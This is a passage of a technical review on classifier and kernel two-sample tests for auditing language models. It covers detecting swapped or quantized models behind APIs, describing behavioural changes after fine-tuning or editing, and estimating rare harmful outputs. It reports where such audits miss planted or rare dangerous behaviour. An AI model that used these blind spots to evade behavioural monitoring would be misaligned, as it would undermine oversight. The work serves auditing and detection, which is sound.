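| Gaussian kernel, median bandwidth | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
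| Gaussian kernel, tuned on half the data | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Random forest, accuracy | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Automated score-based test | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| MMDAgg | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| MMD-FUSE | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| English and colleagues' test | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.12 |

Both classifiers easily beat a single Gaussian kernel, even a tuned one. The aggregated tests beat the classifiers on the second and third versions, by up to 0.19. MMDAgg and the automated classifier perform about equally on the fourth. None of the tests works well on the hardest version.

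The new test in the last row requires no training. It simulates a gradual, noisy path from each item in one sample to each item in the other. If both samples come from the same distribution, the paths look the same in both directions. The test compares the mixture of points at a time close to the start with the mixture at a time equally close to the end, and gets its p-value by shuffling the labels. English and colleagues tried it only on Blob and on reduced-size digits, and they expect its power to fall as the number of dimensions grows.

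Other recent work has improved learned kernels. *DUAL* (2025) trains several kernels together on half the data and rewards them for detecting different things. On the other half, it keeps only the components that point in the same direction as they did in training. It had more power than MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE, a single deep kernel and the automated classifier test on Blob, real and generated digits, and two versions of the photograph collection ImageNet. Removing either the reward for variety or the selection step lowered the power on Blob. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) makes a simpler change, rescaling the MMD according to how concentrated the samples are, as measured by the kernel. This raised average power for all four types of kernel tested, including deep ones.

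None of these methods has become the standard. *LOTTERY* (2026) still compares its own method with a score-based classifier, deep kernels and both aggregated tests.

### Why the rankings differ

Liu and colleagues found that deep kernels beat classifiers, but Kübler and colleagues found the reverse. A likely reason is that the studies put different amounts of effort into each discriminator. Liu and colleagues used one classifier design for each type of data, with settings from a rough search on a single validation set. Kübler and colleagues had AutoGluon search for a suitable classifier every time, but for the deep kernel they reused the designs and settings that Liu and colleagues had chosen for different tasks.

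The shift benchmark gives a rough idea of how much such a search helps. It includes an accuracy test from an earlier study that used the same classifier design for every shift. With 100 images in each sample, that test had a power of 0.21, while the automated accuracy test had 0.43. This difference of 0.22 is far larger than the difference of 0.03 between MMDAgg and the automated score-based test at the same sample size. A poor choice of classifier can therefore affect power more than the choice between a classifier and a kernel.

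The type of model matters too. Kübler and colleagues' automated test detected the difference in Blob 98% of the time with 360 points in each sample. English and colleagues ran a version of the same test without neural networks, on the same problem and with the same number of points, and detected the difference only 49% of the time. The remaining models probably included many decision trees, which usually split the data on one coordinate at a time and so have trouble with diagonally stretched clusters.

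Sample size explains some of the remaining disagreement. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) notes that a kernel trained on too few items overfits, and so does a discriminator. English and colleagues' digit task left only 100 images from each sample for training, which favours the aggregated tests. But the automated test was already ahead of MMDAgg at 200 images in the shift benchmark, so size can't be the whole explanation. The two benchmarks also contain different kinds of change, and each list of kernels suits some changes better than others.

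Most of these researchers were testing their own methods, and in nearly every study the new test came out at or near the top. This can happen without any unfairness, because people know how to get the best out of a method they designed and often run its competitors with default settings. MMDAgg's developers, for example, proposed different settings for the shift benchmark from the ones Kübler and colleagues used, and ran it again themselves.

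English and colleagues compared classifiers with aggregated kernels and had invented neither, so they had less reason to favour either one. Their results are good evidence that aggregated kernels are a better choice than random forests and similar models when there are a few hundred items. They didn't test neural networks, so the results don't show how aggregated kernels compare with a well-tuned neural discriminator.

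## Choosing a discriminator for language model outputs

Language models differ enough in style that a trained classifier can often identify which model wrote a single response. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of such a classifier in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. They collected 11,000 responses from each model, using 10,000 from each for training and the other 1,000 for validation.

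Sun and colleagues' main discriminator was LLM2vec, an encoder built from a language model. An encoder turns a text into a list of numbers, its embedding. The researchers added a layer that predicts the source from the embedding, then trained this layer and part of the encoder together. The classifier read only the first 512 tokens of each response.

| Sources to tell apart | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
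| Five chat models | 97.1% | 20% |
| Pairs of these | 97.2–99.9% | 50% |
| Four small open-weight chat models | 96.3% | 25% |
| Pairs of these | 96.1–99.9% | 50% |
| The same four before chat training | 87.3% | 25% |
| Four sizes of Qwen2.5 | 59.8% | 25% |
| Pairs of these | 63.1–85.5% | 50% |
| Pairs of decoding methods, one model | 50.0–59.6% | 50% |

The classifier almost perfectly separated the five chat models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. It had more trouble telling apart different sizes of the same model. It was right 85.5% of the time for Qwen2.5 with 14 and 72 billion parameters, but only 63.1% for 14 and 32 billion. From a single response, it is therefore easy to catch a provider that swaps in another company's model, but much harder to catch one that swaps in a slightly smaller version of the same model.

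The small chat models used greedy decoding, so their results reflect only the most likely token at each step. The patterns carried over to new prompts. A classifier trained on UltraChat, a set of mostly synthetic conversations, correctly identified which of the four models wrote a response 92.4% of the time on WildChat, which contains real conversations. Asking the models for short answers or plain text lowered accuracy by only three to five percentage points.

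Fine-tuning can greatly change a model's style. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT conversations, a classifier's accuracy at telling their outputs apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They also fine-tuned one Qwen model twice, once on Llama's responses and once on Gemma's, and a classifier told the two versions' outputs apart with 98.9% accuracy.

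### Turning a reported accuracy into a test

Sun and colleagues report accuracies but not p-values or power. Their validation set has 1,000 responses from each model, or 2,000 for a pair. If the two models were identical, the accuracy would have a standard deviation of √(1/8000), or 1.12 percentage points, so a test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that they are identical when accuracy exceeds 51.8%.

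The table applies this to decoding methods, assuming 1,000 validation responses for each. Temperature sampling draws from all tokens, top-k sampling from the k most probable ones, and top-p sampling from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to p.

| Decoding methods | Accuracy | Standard deviations above chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy and temperature | 59.6% | 8.6 | below 0.001 |
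| Greedy and top-k | 58.2% | 7.3 | below 0.001 |
| Greedy and top-p | 52.9% | 2.6 | 0.005 |
| Top-k and top-p | 52.1% | 1.9 | 0.03 |
| Temperature and top-p | 51.0% | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| Temperature and top-k | 50.0% | 0.0 | 0.50 |

With six tests, a simple correction requires a p-value below 0.05/6, or 0.008. Only the three comparisons with greedy decoding pass.

With more than two models, chance is one divided by the number of models. In one experiment, ten training samples were enough for 40.3% accuracy on the four small chat models. Sun and colleagues compare this with 20%, but chance with four models is 25%. The result is still about 22 standard deviations above chance on 4,000 validation responses.

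Two details affect these conversions. Sun and colleagues tried eight learning rates for the smaller encoders, and if they picked the one with the highest validation accuracy, that accuracy is slightly too high to use as a test statistic. The models also answered the same prompts, so a test that swaps labels within each prompt would be better than the binomial test. It requires the individual predictions, but the binomial p-value is, if anything, too large in this design.

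At these accuracies, a test might need few responses once the discriminator is trained. At 97% accuracy, six held-out responses are enough, because the discriminator labels all six correctly 83% of the time, and six correct labels give a p-value of 1/64. At 63.1% accuracy, the test needs about 90 responses for 80% power. But these discriminators were trained on 10,000 responses per model, and one trained on a few hundred would probably be less accurate.

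### A change that trained encoders missed

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried the same approach for detecting quantization. They compared each of four open-weight models with two 8-bit versions, using four encoders and again 10,000 training and 1,000 validation responses per version. All 32 accuracies fell between 48.7% and 51.7%. The highest has a p-value of 0.07 on its own, which is unsurprising for the highest of 32 results.

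A single test of this size has 80% power only if the true accuracy is at least 52.8%. The 32 results together are more informative, with an average of 50.15%. The upper 95% confidence bound on the true average would be about 51.1% even if the eight results for each model were perfectly correlated. These encoders therefore learned almost nothing useful about quantization from 10,000 responses per version.

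That doesn't mean the response distributions were nearly the same. Gao and colleagues' kernel test usually detected 8-bit quantization of Llama 3 8B. Cai and colleagues ran a similar test on smaller models and found power below 0.2, so the evidence conflicts. Neither test was run on the texts given to the encoders.

The encoders may have failed because they relied on style differences that hold across prompts, whereas quantization may change the responses to each prompt in a different way. Greedy decoding is a clearer example of the same problem. A model that decodes greedily normally gives the same answer when a question is repeated, while a model that samples usually doesn't. Sending a prompt several times reveals this difference, but a discriminator can't detect it by reading one response at a time, to prompts it has never seen. An analyst who expects prompt-specific changes should send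 each prompt several times, then either use a kernel that compares responses to the same prompt or train the discriminator on some of each prompt's responses and test it on the rest.

### What the classifier needs to see

Sun and colleagues altered the responses in several ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| Version of the responses | Five chat models | Four small chat models | Four base models |
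|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| No punctuation or formatting | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| The same, with words shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| The same, with letters shuffled | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarised | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |

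Once punctuation is removed, shuffling the words lowers accuracy on the chat models by only about six more points, which means much of the signal is in which words a model uses and how often. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". Formatting alone identified the chat models about three quarters of the time, perhaps because chat training gives each model its own way of using headings and lists. Base models, by contrast, mostly write plain text.

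In the rewriting experiments, another language model, such as GPT-4o mini, paraphrased, translated or summarised every response. Accuracy for the chat models stayed above 90% after paraphrasing or translation, which Sun and colleagues take as evidence that the models' responses also differ in meaning. But a paraphrase usually keeps the original's length and order of points, so some of the remaining signal may come from structure. Summaries remove much of that structure, and accuracy drops to about 58%, still well above chance.

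### Results on newer models

All of these chat models date from 2024. Two studies from late 2026 found that newer ones are still easy to tell apart.

*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reran Sun and colleagues' method on texts of 90 to 220 words from five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama). With nearly 30,000 training texts per family, the method identified the right family 99.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 95.0% on new subject areas, 72.0% on later versions of the same models, and 65.3% when both changed.

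A classifier two-sample test normally avoids this decline because its classifier is trained on outputs from the two models being compared. The decline matters if an analyst reuses an existing classifier to save data. Reuse lets every new response go into the test and doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, but a classifier trained on old versions may have little power on new ones. Ko and colleagues reduced the decline with a different kind of discriminator, which learns to predict each model family's text and then checks which family's predictions best fit a new text, limiting the influence of any one token. It was right 84.3% of the time on later versions and 74.3% when the subject changed too.

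*Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) compared two discriminators on models from 2026. One was a linear model that used counts of words and short strings of characters, plus 43 measures of style such as length and punctuation. The other was a fine-tuned LLM2vec. Tian set each discriminator's threshold to wrongly flag 5% of the genuine model's replies, but the actual rates were 6% to 12%. The table shows how often each discriminator flagged a single reply from the other model.

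| Genuine model | Other model | Linear model | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | MiniMax M3 | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | 51% | 97% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 83% | 98% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | MiniMax M3 | 41% | 68% |

The encoder's advantage is largest for two models from the same company, which probably share much of their vocabulary. The 11 models used to train both discriminators did not include MiniMax M3, which may explain the encoder's lower rate in the last row. The linear model could still support a test. A rule that flags 51% of one model's replies and at most 12% of the other's is right at least 69.5% of the time. At that accuracy, about 40 held-out replies give 80% power.

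### Four kinds of discriminator

The simplest option is a linear model on word counts. Sun and colleagues counted single words and pairs of adjacent words, gave less weight to those that appear in many responses, and fitted a logistic regression. This identified which of the five chat models wrote a response 85.5% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the fine-tuned encoder on text without punctuation. The linear model trains quickly, and its weights show which words it relied on, but it can miss differences that depend on longer-range word order. For example, if one model recommends surgery over medication and another recommends medication over surgery, their word counts may be nearly the same.

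Another option is to keep an encoder fixed and train only a linear layer on its embeddings. This layer often has about a thousand weights, far fewer than a full encoder, so it suits an analyst with a few hundred responses. However, the layer can only use information that the encoder preserves. Many encoders are trained to give similar embeddings to texts with the same meaning, so they may discard formatting or word choice. In the image experiments, pretrained features similarly hid faint noise. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned all their encoders, so their accuracies don't show how well fixed embeddings would work.

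Fine-tuning the encoder lets it learn features that the original training ignored. It gave the best results in these studies, but it needs more data. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, accuracy kept rising until about 10,000 training samples. The choice of encoder also matters, especially when the models are hard to tell apart:

| Encoder | Five chat models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 90.8% | 69.8% |
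| BERT | 91.1% | 66.0% |
| T5 | 90.5% | 67.9% |
| GPT-2 | 92.1% | 80.2% |
| LLM2vec | 97.1% | 87.3% |

A fine-tuned encoder can overfit a small training set, and it misses any text beyond its input limit. The limit hardly matters for ordinary chat responses. Accuracy levelled off after 256 tokens, and the first token alone was enough for about 50% accuracy, because each model tends to start with particular words. But a discriminator that reads only the first 512 tokens can't detect mistakes that a model makes only later in a long program.

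The last option needs no training. An analyst can show a language model a few labelled responses, or a description of how the two sources differ, and ask it to classify new ones. Nearly all the responses are then available for the test, although any that appear in the instructions must stay out of the held-out set. The prompted model may notice a difference in tone or reasoning that is hard to learn from a few hundred examples. It is likely to miss small changes in frequency, such as a model using "the" slightly less often, because a handful of examples is too few to reveal them. Sun and colleagues used language models only to describe differences between responses and did not measure how well they classified new ones. (A later section covers tests built on such descriptions.)

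Combining discriminators can help. Tian scored four replies from each conversation and detected a substituted model 81% of the time with the linear model, 89% with the encoder and 92% with the average of their scores. An analyst with a few hundred responses could reasonably start with word counts and fixed embeddings, then compare each of them and their average by cross-validation within the training set. Fine-tuning is probably worth trying only with thousands of responses.

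### One-word answers

The choice of prompts can matter as much as the choice of discriminator. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) asked 94 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a smell" and "Name a poet". Most models tend to give the same popular answers, but each also repeats some unusual ones. For example, one model keeps answering "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, where others answer "lavender".

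The discriminator is a naive Bayes classifier, which needs only counts. For each model, it adds up

log( (n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V) )

over all the new answers and picks the model with the highest total. Here n is the number of times the model gave that answer before, N is the number of earlier answers it gave to that question, and V is the number of different answers from all models, plus one. Adding 0.1 keeps an answer that a model has never given from ruling that model out.

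Suppose V is 20, and one model answered "petrichor" five times out of six while another never did. The estimated probabilities are 5.1/8 = 0.64 and 0.1/8 = 0.0125, so one more "petrichor" favours the first model by a factor of 51. The method treats answers to different questions as independent, so it multiplies their factors.

Parikh built each model's profile from six answers per question and tested it on the other two. With one answer to each of ten random questions, the classifier picked the right model out of 94 in 54.5% of cases, compared with 1.1% by chance. Accuracy rose to 78.2% with 20 questions and 92.5% with 40. The classifier also identified all ten models that Parikh queried through a second company under code names. Adding a short system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points.

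A similar approach is to prompt for random numbers, since models also choose some digits more often than others. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) trained a classifier on 179 features of short random strings and distinguished models within the Qwen3 family with an AUC of 0.99. Such prompts can identify a model from very little text, but they can't show whether its code or essays have changed.

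Identifying a model is also a different task from testing whether two response distributions are equal. Parikh did both for 96 commercial endpoints, each one company's service for one of 13 open models. The classifier matched 92 endpoints to the model the company claimed to serve. A permutation test, which shuffled labels within each question, compared each endpoint with other companies' endpoints for the same model. It flagged 22, including the four mismatches. The other 18 were closest to the claimed model, but their answers differed from those of other companies' endpoints, in some cases perhaps because of different reasoning settings.

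The clearest mismatch was an endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick whose answers matched Gemma 4's. Two of three replies also gave the model's name as Gemma 4, and the billed token counts matched Gemma 4's exactly. The provider told Parikh it was serving Meta's official release of Maverick, but did not address the token counts.

### Learned and fixed statistics on the same text

Parikh also tried a fixed measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, on the same answers. It compares two sets of answer frequencies directly, without weighing the evidence from each answer. With one answer to each of 40 questions, it identified the right model 64.8% of the time, compared with 92.0% for naive Bayes. With two answers to each, the figures were 84.6% and 96.9%. Parikh attributes the gap to the difficulty of estimating a distance between distributions from one or two answers per question. The comparison covers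 only identification, so it doesn't give the power of a test between two models.

Tian's study comes closer to such a test. In each conversation, the genuine model wrote the first four replies, and then either it or a substitute wrote the next four. For each later reply, Tian obtained four reference replies to the same conversation from the genuine model and checked whether the later reply stood out from them. The table covers 240 conversations with a substitute and 160 without one.

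| Statistic | Substitutes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the encoder's score | 82% | 5% |
| MMD, kernel that matches characters by position | 58% | 8% |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel on the encoder's embeddings | 100% | 5% |

(The comparison of discriminators above combines the four ranks differently, which gives the encoder's score 89%.) The fixed character kernel does worst, and the best result comes from learning a representation and then comparing replies within it, as Liu and colleagues recommend. But both learned statistics also used a large set of earlier conversations with 11 models, including most of the substitutes, while the character kernel used only the replies and references. The encoder's score was trained to separate the genuine model from ten others at once, which may work less well than training it against one substitute.

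Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, trained each method on the same 3,100 paragraphs, but they compared human writing with machine writing rather than one model's outputs with another's. They treated the sentences of each test paragraph as a sample. The table shows each method's power to distinguish human text from text by ChatGPT and two smaller models.

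| Test | ChatGPT | GPT3-S | GPT-Neo-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, accuracy | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Classifier, average score | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Tuned Gaussian kernel | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Deep kernel | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

As with images, using the classifier's scores instead of counting its correct answers gives a large gain, and a deep kernel adds a little more. A single Gaussian kernel does badly even with a tuned bandwidth. The researchers did not test aggregated kernels, which were the strongest competitors to classifiers on small image samples.

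*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) compared several untrained statistics, including an MMD, Hotelling's test and counts of nearest neighbours, on fixed embeddings of scientific abstracts by humans and GPT-4. Most detected the difference between the two sources reliably at moderate sample sizes, so fixed embeddings preserve at least this difference. The formula for the paper's own test gave false-alarm rates that could differ from 5%, and shuffling the labels corrected this. The comparison did not include a trained discriminator.

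No published study appears to have compared a trained discriminator with a fixed kernel on the same responses from two language models, with each method given the same total number of responses. A fair comparison would count the discriminator's training data toward that total, and would include aggregated kernels and prompts that both models answer several times. Without such a comparison, it is unclear which method an analyst with a few hundred responses should prefer.

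## Finding out what the discriminator noticed

The p-value from a classifier two-sample test can show that two models respond differently, but not how they differ or whether the difference matters for safety. In the image experiments described earlier, for example, the classifier could detect images from every generator that Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested by their faint checkerboard patterns, whether the images looked good or bad.

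### Harmless habits in text

In text, length, formatting and opening phrases can have the same effect. For example, Sun and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tends to open with "certainly". *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that, on prompts from real conversations, the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used a table in 0.7% of its responses and a preview version in 13.9%.

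A discriminator could label every response with a table "preview" and every other response "stable". Its accuracy would be ½ × 0.139 + ½ × 0.993 = 0.566. A permutation test would need only about 110 held-out responses to detect this difference with 80% power, though few customers would consider extra tables a safety problem.

Training leads the discriminator to pick up on habits like this because they affect many responses. The usual training loss measures how well the discriminator predicts the labels and gives no extra weight to a response that contains instructions for a weapon.

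### Removing a feature and testing again

An analyst who suspects that formatting explains a result can strip it from both models' responses, train a new discriminator and repeat the test. The new test is valid because identical response distributions remain identical after the same edit. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) points out that reducing data to a summary can never increase this distance, and the same is true of any fixed edit. If the test rejects again, the edited texts must still differ. But traces of the removed feature may survive. For example, a model that writes short answers reaches its conclusion sooner, so cutting every response to 50 words doesn't completely hide the difference in length.

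The analyst can instead control the feature through the prompt. Sun and colleagues asked for short answers or plain text and found that accuracy fell only slightly. However, adding an instruction changes the distribution of responses, so these results describe how the models behave when users give that instruction.

### Reading scores and weights

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also suggest looking at the items with the most extreme scores. In their experiments, the pictures that the discriminator labelled as generated with high confidence looked worse than those it classified with low confidence. With text, an analyst might read the 20 highest-scoring responses for each model. Any pattern the analyst notices is tentative until they check it on other responses.

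Researchers can also inspect the discriminator's weights. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab did this for their classifier of facial expressions, the eyebrows, smile lines and lips stood out. Sun and colleagues used the weights of their linear model to list typical phrases for each language model. But a low weight doesn't prove that a phrase is uninformative, because if two phrases usually occur together, training may give most of the weight to one of them.

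Sun and colleagues also had a language model describe the differences. It described ChatGPT's responses as detailed and engaging, and Claude's as concise and direct. The researchers didn't check these descriptions on new responses.

### Testing a difference stated in words

Pope and colleagues added that check. Their method has five steps:

1. Group related prompts into contexts and collect responses to them from both models.
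2. Split each context by prompt into a part for proposing differences and a part for testing them.
3. Show a language model, GPT-5, about 20 responses from each model and ask it to describe the difference in at most 100 words, with more attention to content than to style.
4. Give a second language model this description and one held-out response, without revealing the source. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the first model.
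5. Test whether the first model's responses tend to score higher.

The last step uses the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of scores. Its statistic is a rescaled AUC, where the AUC is the probability that a random response from the first model scores higher than one from the second. If the description is useless, the AUC is 0.5 on average, with a standard error of about 1/√(3N) for N scores. With 120 scores, a single description needs an AUC of at least 0.587 to pass at the 5% level.

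Testing 135 descriptions this way would produce many false alarms, so Pope and colleagues control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of accepted descriptions that are false. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × rank/135, and accepts that description and all those ranked before it. If the two models were identical, every accepted description would be false, so the chance of accepting any would be at most about 5%. The procedure can therefore also serve as a test of the null hypothesis.

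### Recovering planted personas

Pope and colleagues first tried the method on differences they had created. They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with the same model instructed to answer as a certain kind of person, such as someone who wants power or believes in Hinduism. They did this for 36 personas, each time using 35 contexts about the other personas.

On average, 34.6 of the 35 descriptions passed. Their mean AUC was 0.94 on new prompts from the same context and 0.88 on prompts from other contexts. In one example, the model with the Hindu persona cited the Vedas and Puranas in response to a prompt about same-sex attraction, and the resulting description correctly attributed a Hindu outlook to the model.

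Many descriptions passed without naming the persona. According to a separate judge model, descriptions from 65% of contexts named it, and every run had at least one that did. The share was lowest, at 10%, for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model rarely expressed even when instructed to, and highest, at 88%, for a desire to influence the world. Descriptions that didn't name the persona still had a mean AUC of 0.90, so a description can separate two models well without identifying what changed.

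This was a fairly easy test, because a persona can affect almost every answer. Changes to a model's weights are often harder to see.

### Three real modifications

The researchers then studied three modified models. For reasoning distillation, they compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. For knowledge editing, they changed ten facts directly in the weights of Llama 3 8B. For unlearning, they used a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs, with their mean AUC in parentheses.

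| Modification | Statements about personality and values (135 contexts) | Sentences to complete (50) | Questions about misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 (0.74) | 25 (0.70) | 13 (0.71) |
| Knowledge editing | 41 (0.63) | 37 (0.71) | 13 (0.71) |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |

The distilled model kept to the subject, reasoned step by step and more often rejected harmful statements. One description, from prompts about narcissism, had an AUC of 0.90. But on a standard benchmark, the model's probability of agreeing with narcissistic statements changed by only 0.04. It had mainly started to analyse the statements instead of endorsing or rejecting them.

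Knowledge editing had stranger side effects. One of the ten edits taught the model that Abel Seyler was living in Tirana, the capital of Albania, when he died. The edited model then brought up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in unrelated answers, and described entertainers as political exiles and prisoners. It was also more willing to justify deception. The yes-or-no benchmark detected almost none of this, with an average change of about 0.015.

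The description of entertainers as political figures had an AUC of 0.88, while one that mentioned deception had only 0.58. Ranking the findings by AUC would have put the one most relevant to safety near the bottom.

The unlearned model left more blanks and made more factual errors when completing sentences, although none of the descriptions mentioned Harry Potter. No description passed for the statements about personality and values. The model's responses there may still have changed, because even with 400 scores per description, an AUC had to reach about 0.60 to pass the strictest threshold.

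A description can pass the test even if some of its details are wrong, because most descriptions combine several differences and the test only shows that the combination helps to identify the model. The number that pass also depends on the scoring model. For knowledge editing, an average of 29 descriptions per set of prompts passed with the usual scoring model, but only 14 and 17 passed with two others. Distillation showed the most differences and unlearning the fewest with all three scoring models.

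### Common differences and important ones

Kempf and colleagues compared two ways of producing such descriptions. In the first, a language model lists the differences between paired responses to 1,000 prompts, a program groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group. The second uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal activity into many features, each active on only some texts. This method identifies features that are active much more often on one model's responses than on the other's, and a language model then describes them.

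A judge model checked each description on 500 new pairs of responses. It decided whether the behaviour was present and, if so, which response showed it more. Kempf and colleagues report how often the behaviour appeared (frequency) and, when it did, how often the judge picked the expected model's response (accuracy).

One of their subjects was a version of Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. A description of its responses as much shorter than the original's had a frequency of 82.6% and an accuracy of 94.2%. Its responses averaged 68 tokens, against 496 for the original. A description of its advice as unethical, dangerous or harmful had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%. Someone who used length to guess which response in a pair came from the fine-tuned model, and tossed a coin whenever the behaviour was absent, would be right 86.5% of the time. If they used harmful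 advice instead, they would be right only 51.7% of the time.

Once someone has described the harmful behaviour, though, it is easy to confirm. A frequency of 3.4% is 17 of the 500 pairs, and the judge picked the expected model in all 17. If the two models were equally likely to give such advice, the chance of getting all 17 would be (½)¹⁷, or about 1 in 131,000.

The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency overall, but the language model's descriptions were more general. For example, the language model described the Gemini preview as using tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method detected more pipe and hyphen characters, which form tables in plain text.

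Both methods missed the planted behaviour in a version of Gemma trained to assume that the user is a woman. The behaviour does appear when someone asks what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave it much opportunity to appear, and even on those, it appeared in fewer than 7% of either model's responses, and the two models did not differ significantly. A trained discriminator would probably have missed it too, since the responses contained so little evidence of it.

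### What a description leaves out

A customer can act on a description such as "the update made the model more willing to justify deception", while an accuracy of 58% is much harder to interpret. But a short description covers only the differences that a language model found in a few examples and could put into words, and a trained discriminator can combine hundreds of small differences in word frequency. Pope and colleagues also told their model to favour content over style, which makes it less likely to report some of the strongest signals.

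Neither Pope and colleagues nor Kempf and colleagues trained an ordinary discriminator on the same responses, so their results don't show how much power a test loses by relying on descriptions. An analyst can first test with a trained discriminator, then look for descriptions that explain the result. Removing the described features and retesting shows how much is still unexplained. If accuracy hardly falls, the descriptions have probably missed most of what the discriminator uses.

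### Why a rare danger barely changes accuracy

Suppose a new model gives dangerous instructions in 1% of its responses and otherwise responds exactly like the old one, which never does. As with the rare faults described earlier, the total variation distance is at most 0.01, so no classifier can exceed 50.5% accuracy, a margin of 0.005 over chance. The difference in table use between the two Gemini versions gives a margin of 0.066, about 13 times as large. But a service that produces a million responses a day would give dangerous instructions in 10,000 of them.

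As in the earlier example of rare gibberish, a permutation test needs far fewer held-out responses than a binomial test if the discriminator flags the dangerous responses and nothing else. Here it needs about 1,340 for 80% power, while the binomial test needs about 62,000. But the discriminator first has to learn to recognise dangerous responses, and 500 training responses from the new model would contain only about five.

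The cutoff also matters. In a simulation by Michel and Näf, 1% of one sample came from a separate cluster of points. They trained a random forest and tested it on 10,000 new points from each sample. With the usual cutoff of one half, the forest was right 49.9% of the time, and the p-value was 0.65. With a cutoff of 0.7, it flagged 75 points from the sample with the extra cluster and 13 from the other, and the p-value was below 0.001, though accuracy was still 50.3%. The higher cutoff worked because it excluded the thousands of points on which the forest could do no better than chance.

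An analyst can't try many cutoffs on the held-out data and just report the best. Michel and Näf's method accounts for this search and gives a lower bound on the total variation distance. In their simulation, the bound was 0.0022, while the true distance was just under 0.01. Such a bound helps separate a tiny difference from a large one, but it doesn't show whether the difference is a dangerous response or an extra table.

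### Behaviour too rare to sample

Some behaviours occur in far fewer than 1% of responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent models 313 harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. A discriminator can't detect a behaviour that is missing from its sample, and a sample of 400 responses has only a 4% chance of containing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000.

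Angell and colleagues estimate such probabilities by importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered version, and multiply each harmful answer by

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model.

The average of these values, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original model gives a harmful answer. This can measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, but it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial API don't have.

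*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the test prompts most likely to produce a behaviour to forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. Finding realistic examples is still difficult. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tested methods for sampling responses that show a chosen rare behaviour, and none was both efficient and faithful to the original model.

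A customer with only API access can choose prompts that make the behaviour more likely. If dangerous instructions appear in 1% of ordinary responses but in 30% of responses to questions about chemistry, a test on chemistry questions can reach at most 65% accuracy. A test whose discriminator recognises the instructions would need about 42 held-out responses for 80% power, compared with 1,340 on ordinary prompts.

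## Small-sample audits of commercial model services

Commercial services charge for every response, so an auditor often has only a few hundred. A test based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a fixed kernel can use all of them, while a classifier two-sample test needs some to train the discriminator.

### The Hamming kernel

Gao and colleagues built their audit on the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token. For a single prompt, the squared MMD with this kernel equals

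MMD² = Σ (Pᵢ(v) − Qᵢ(v))²,

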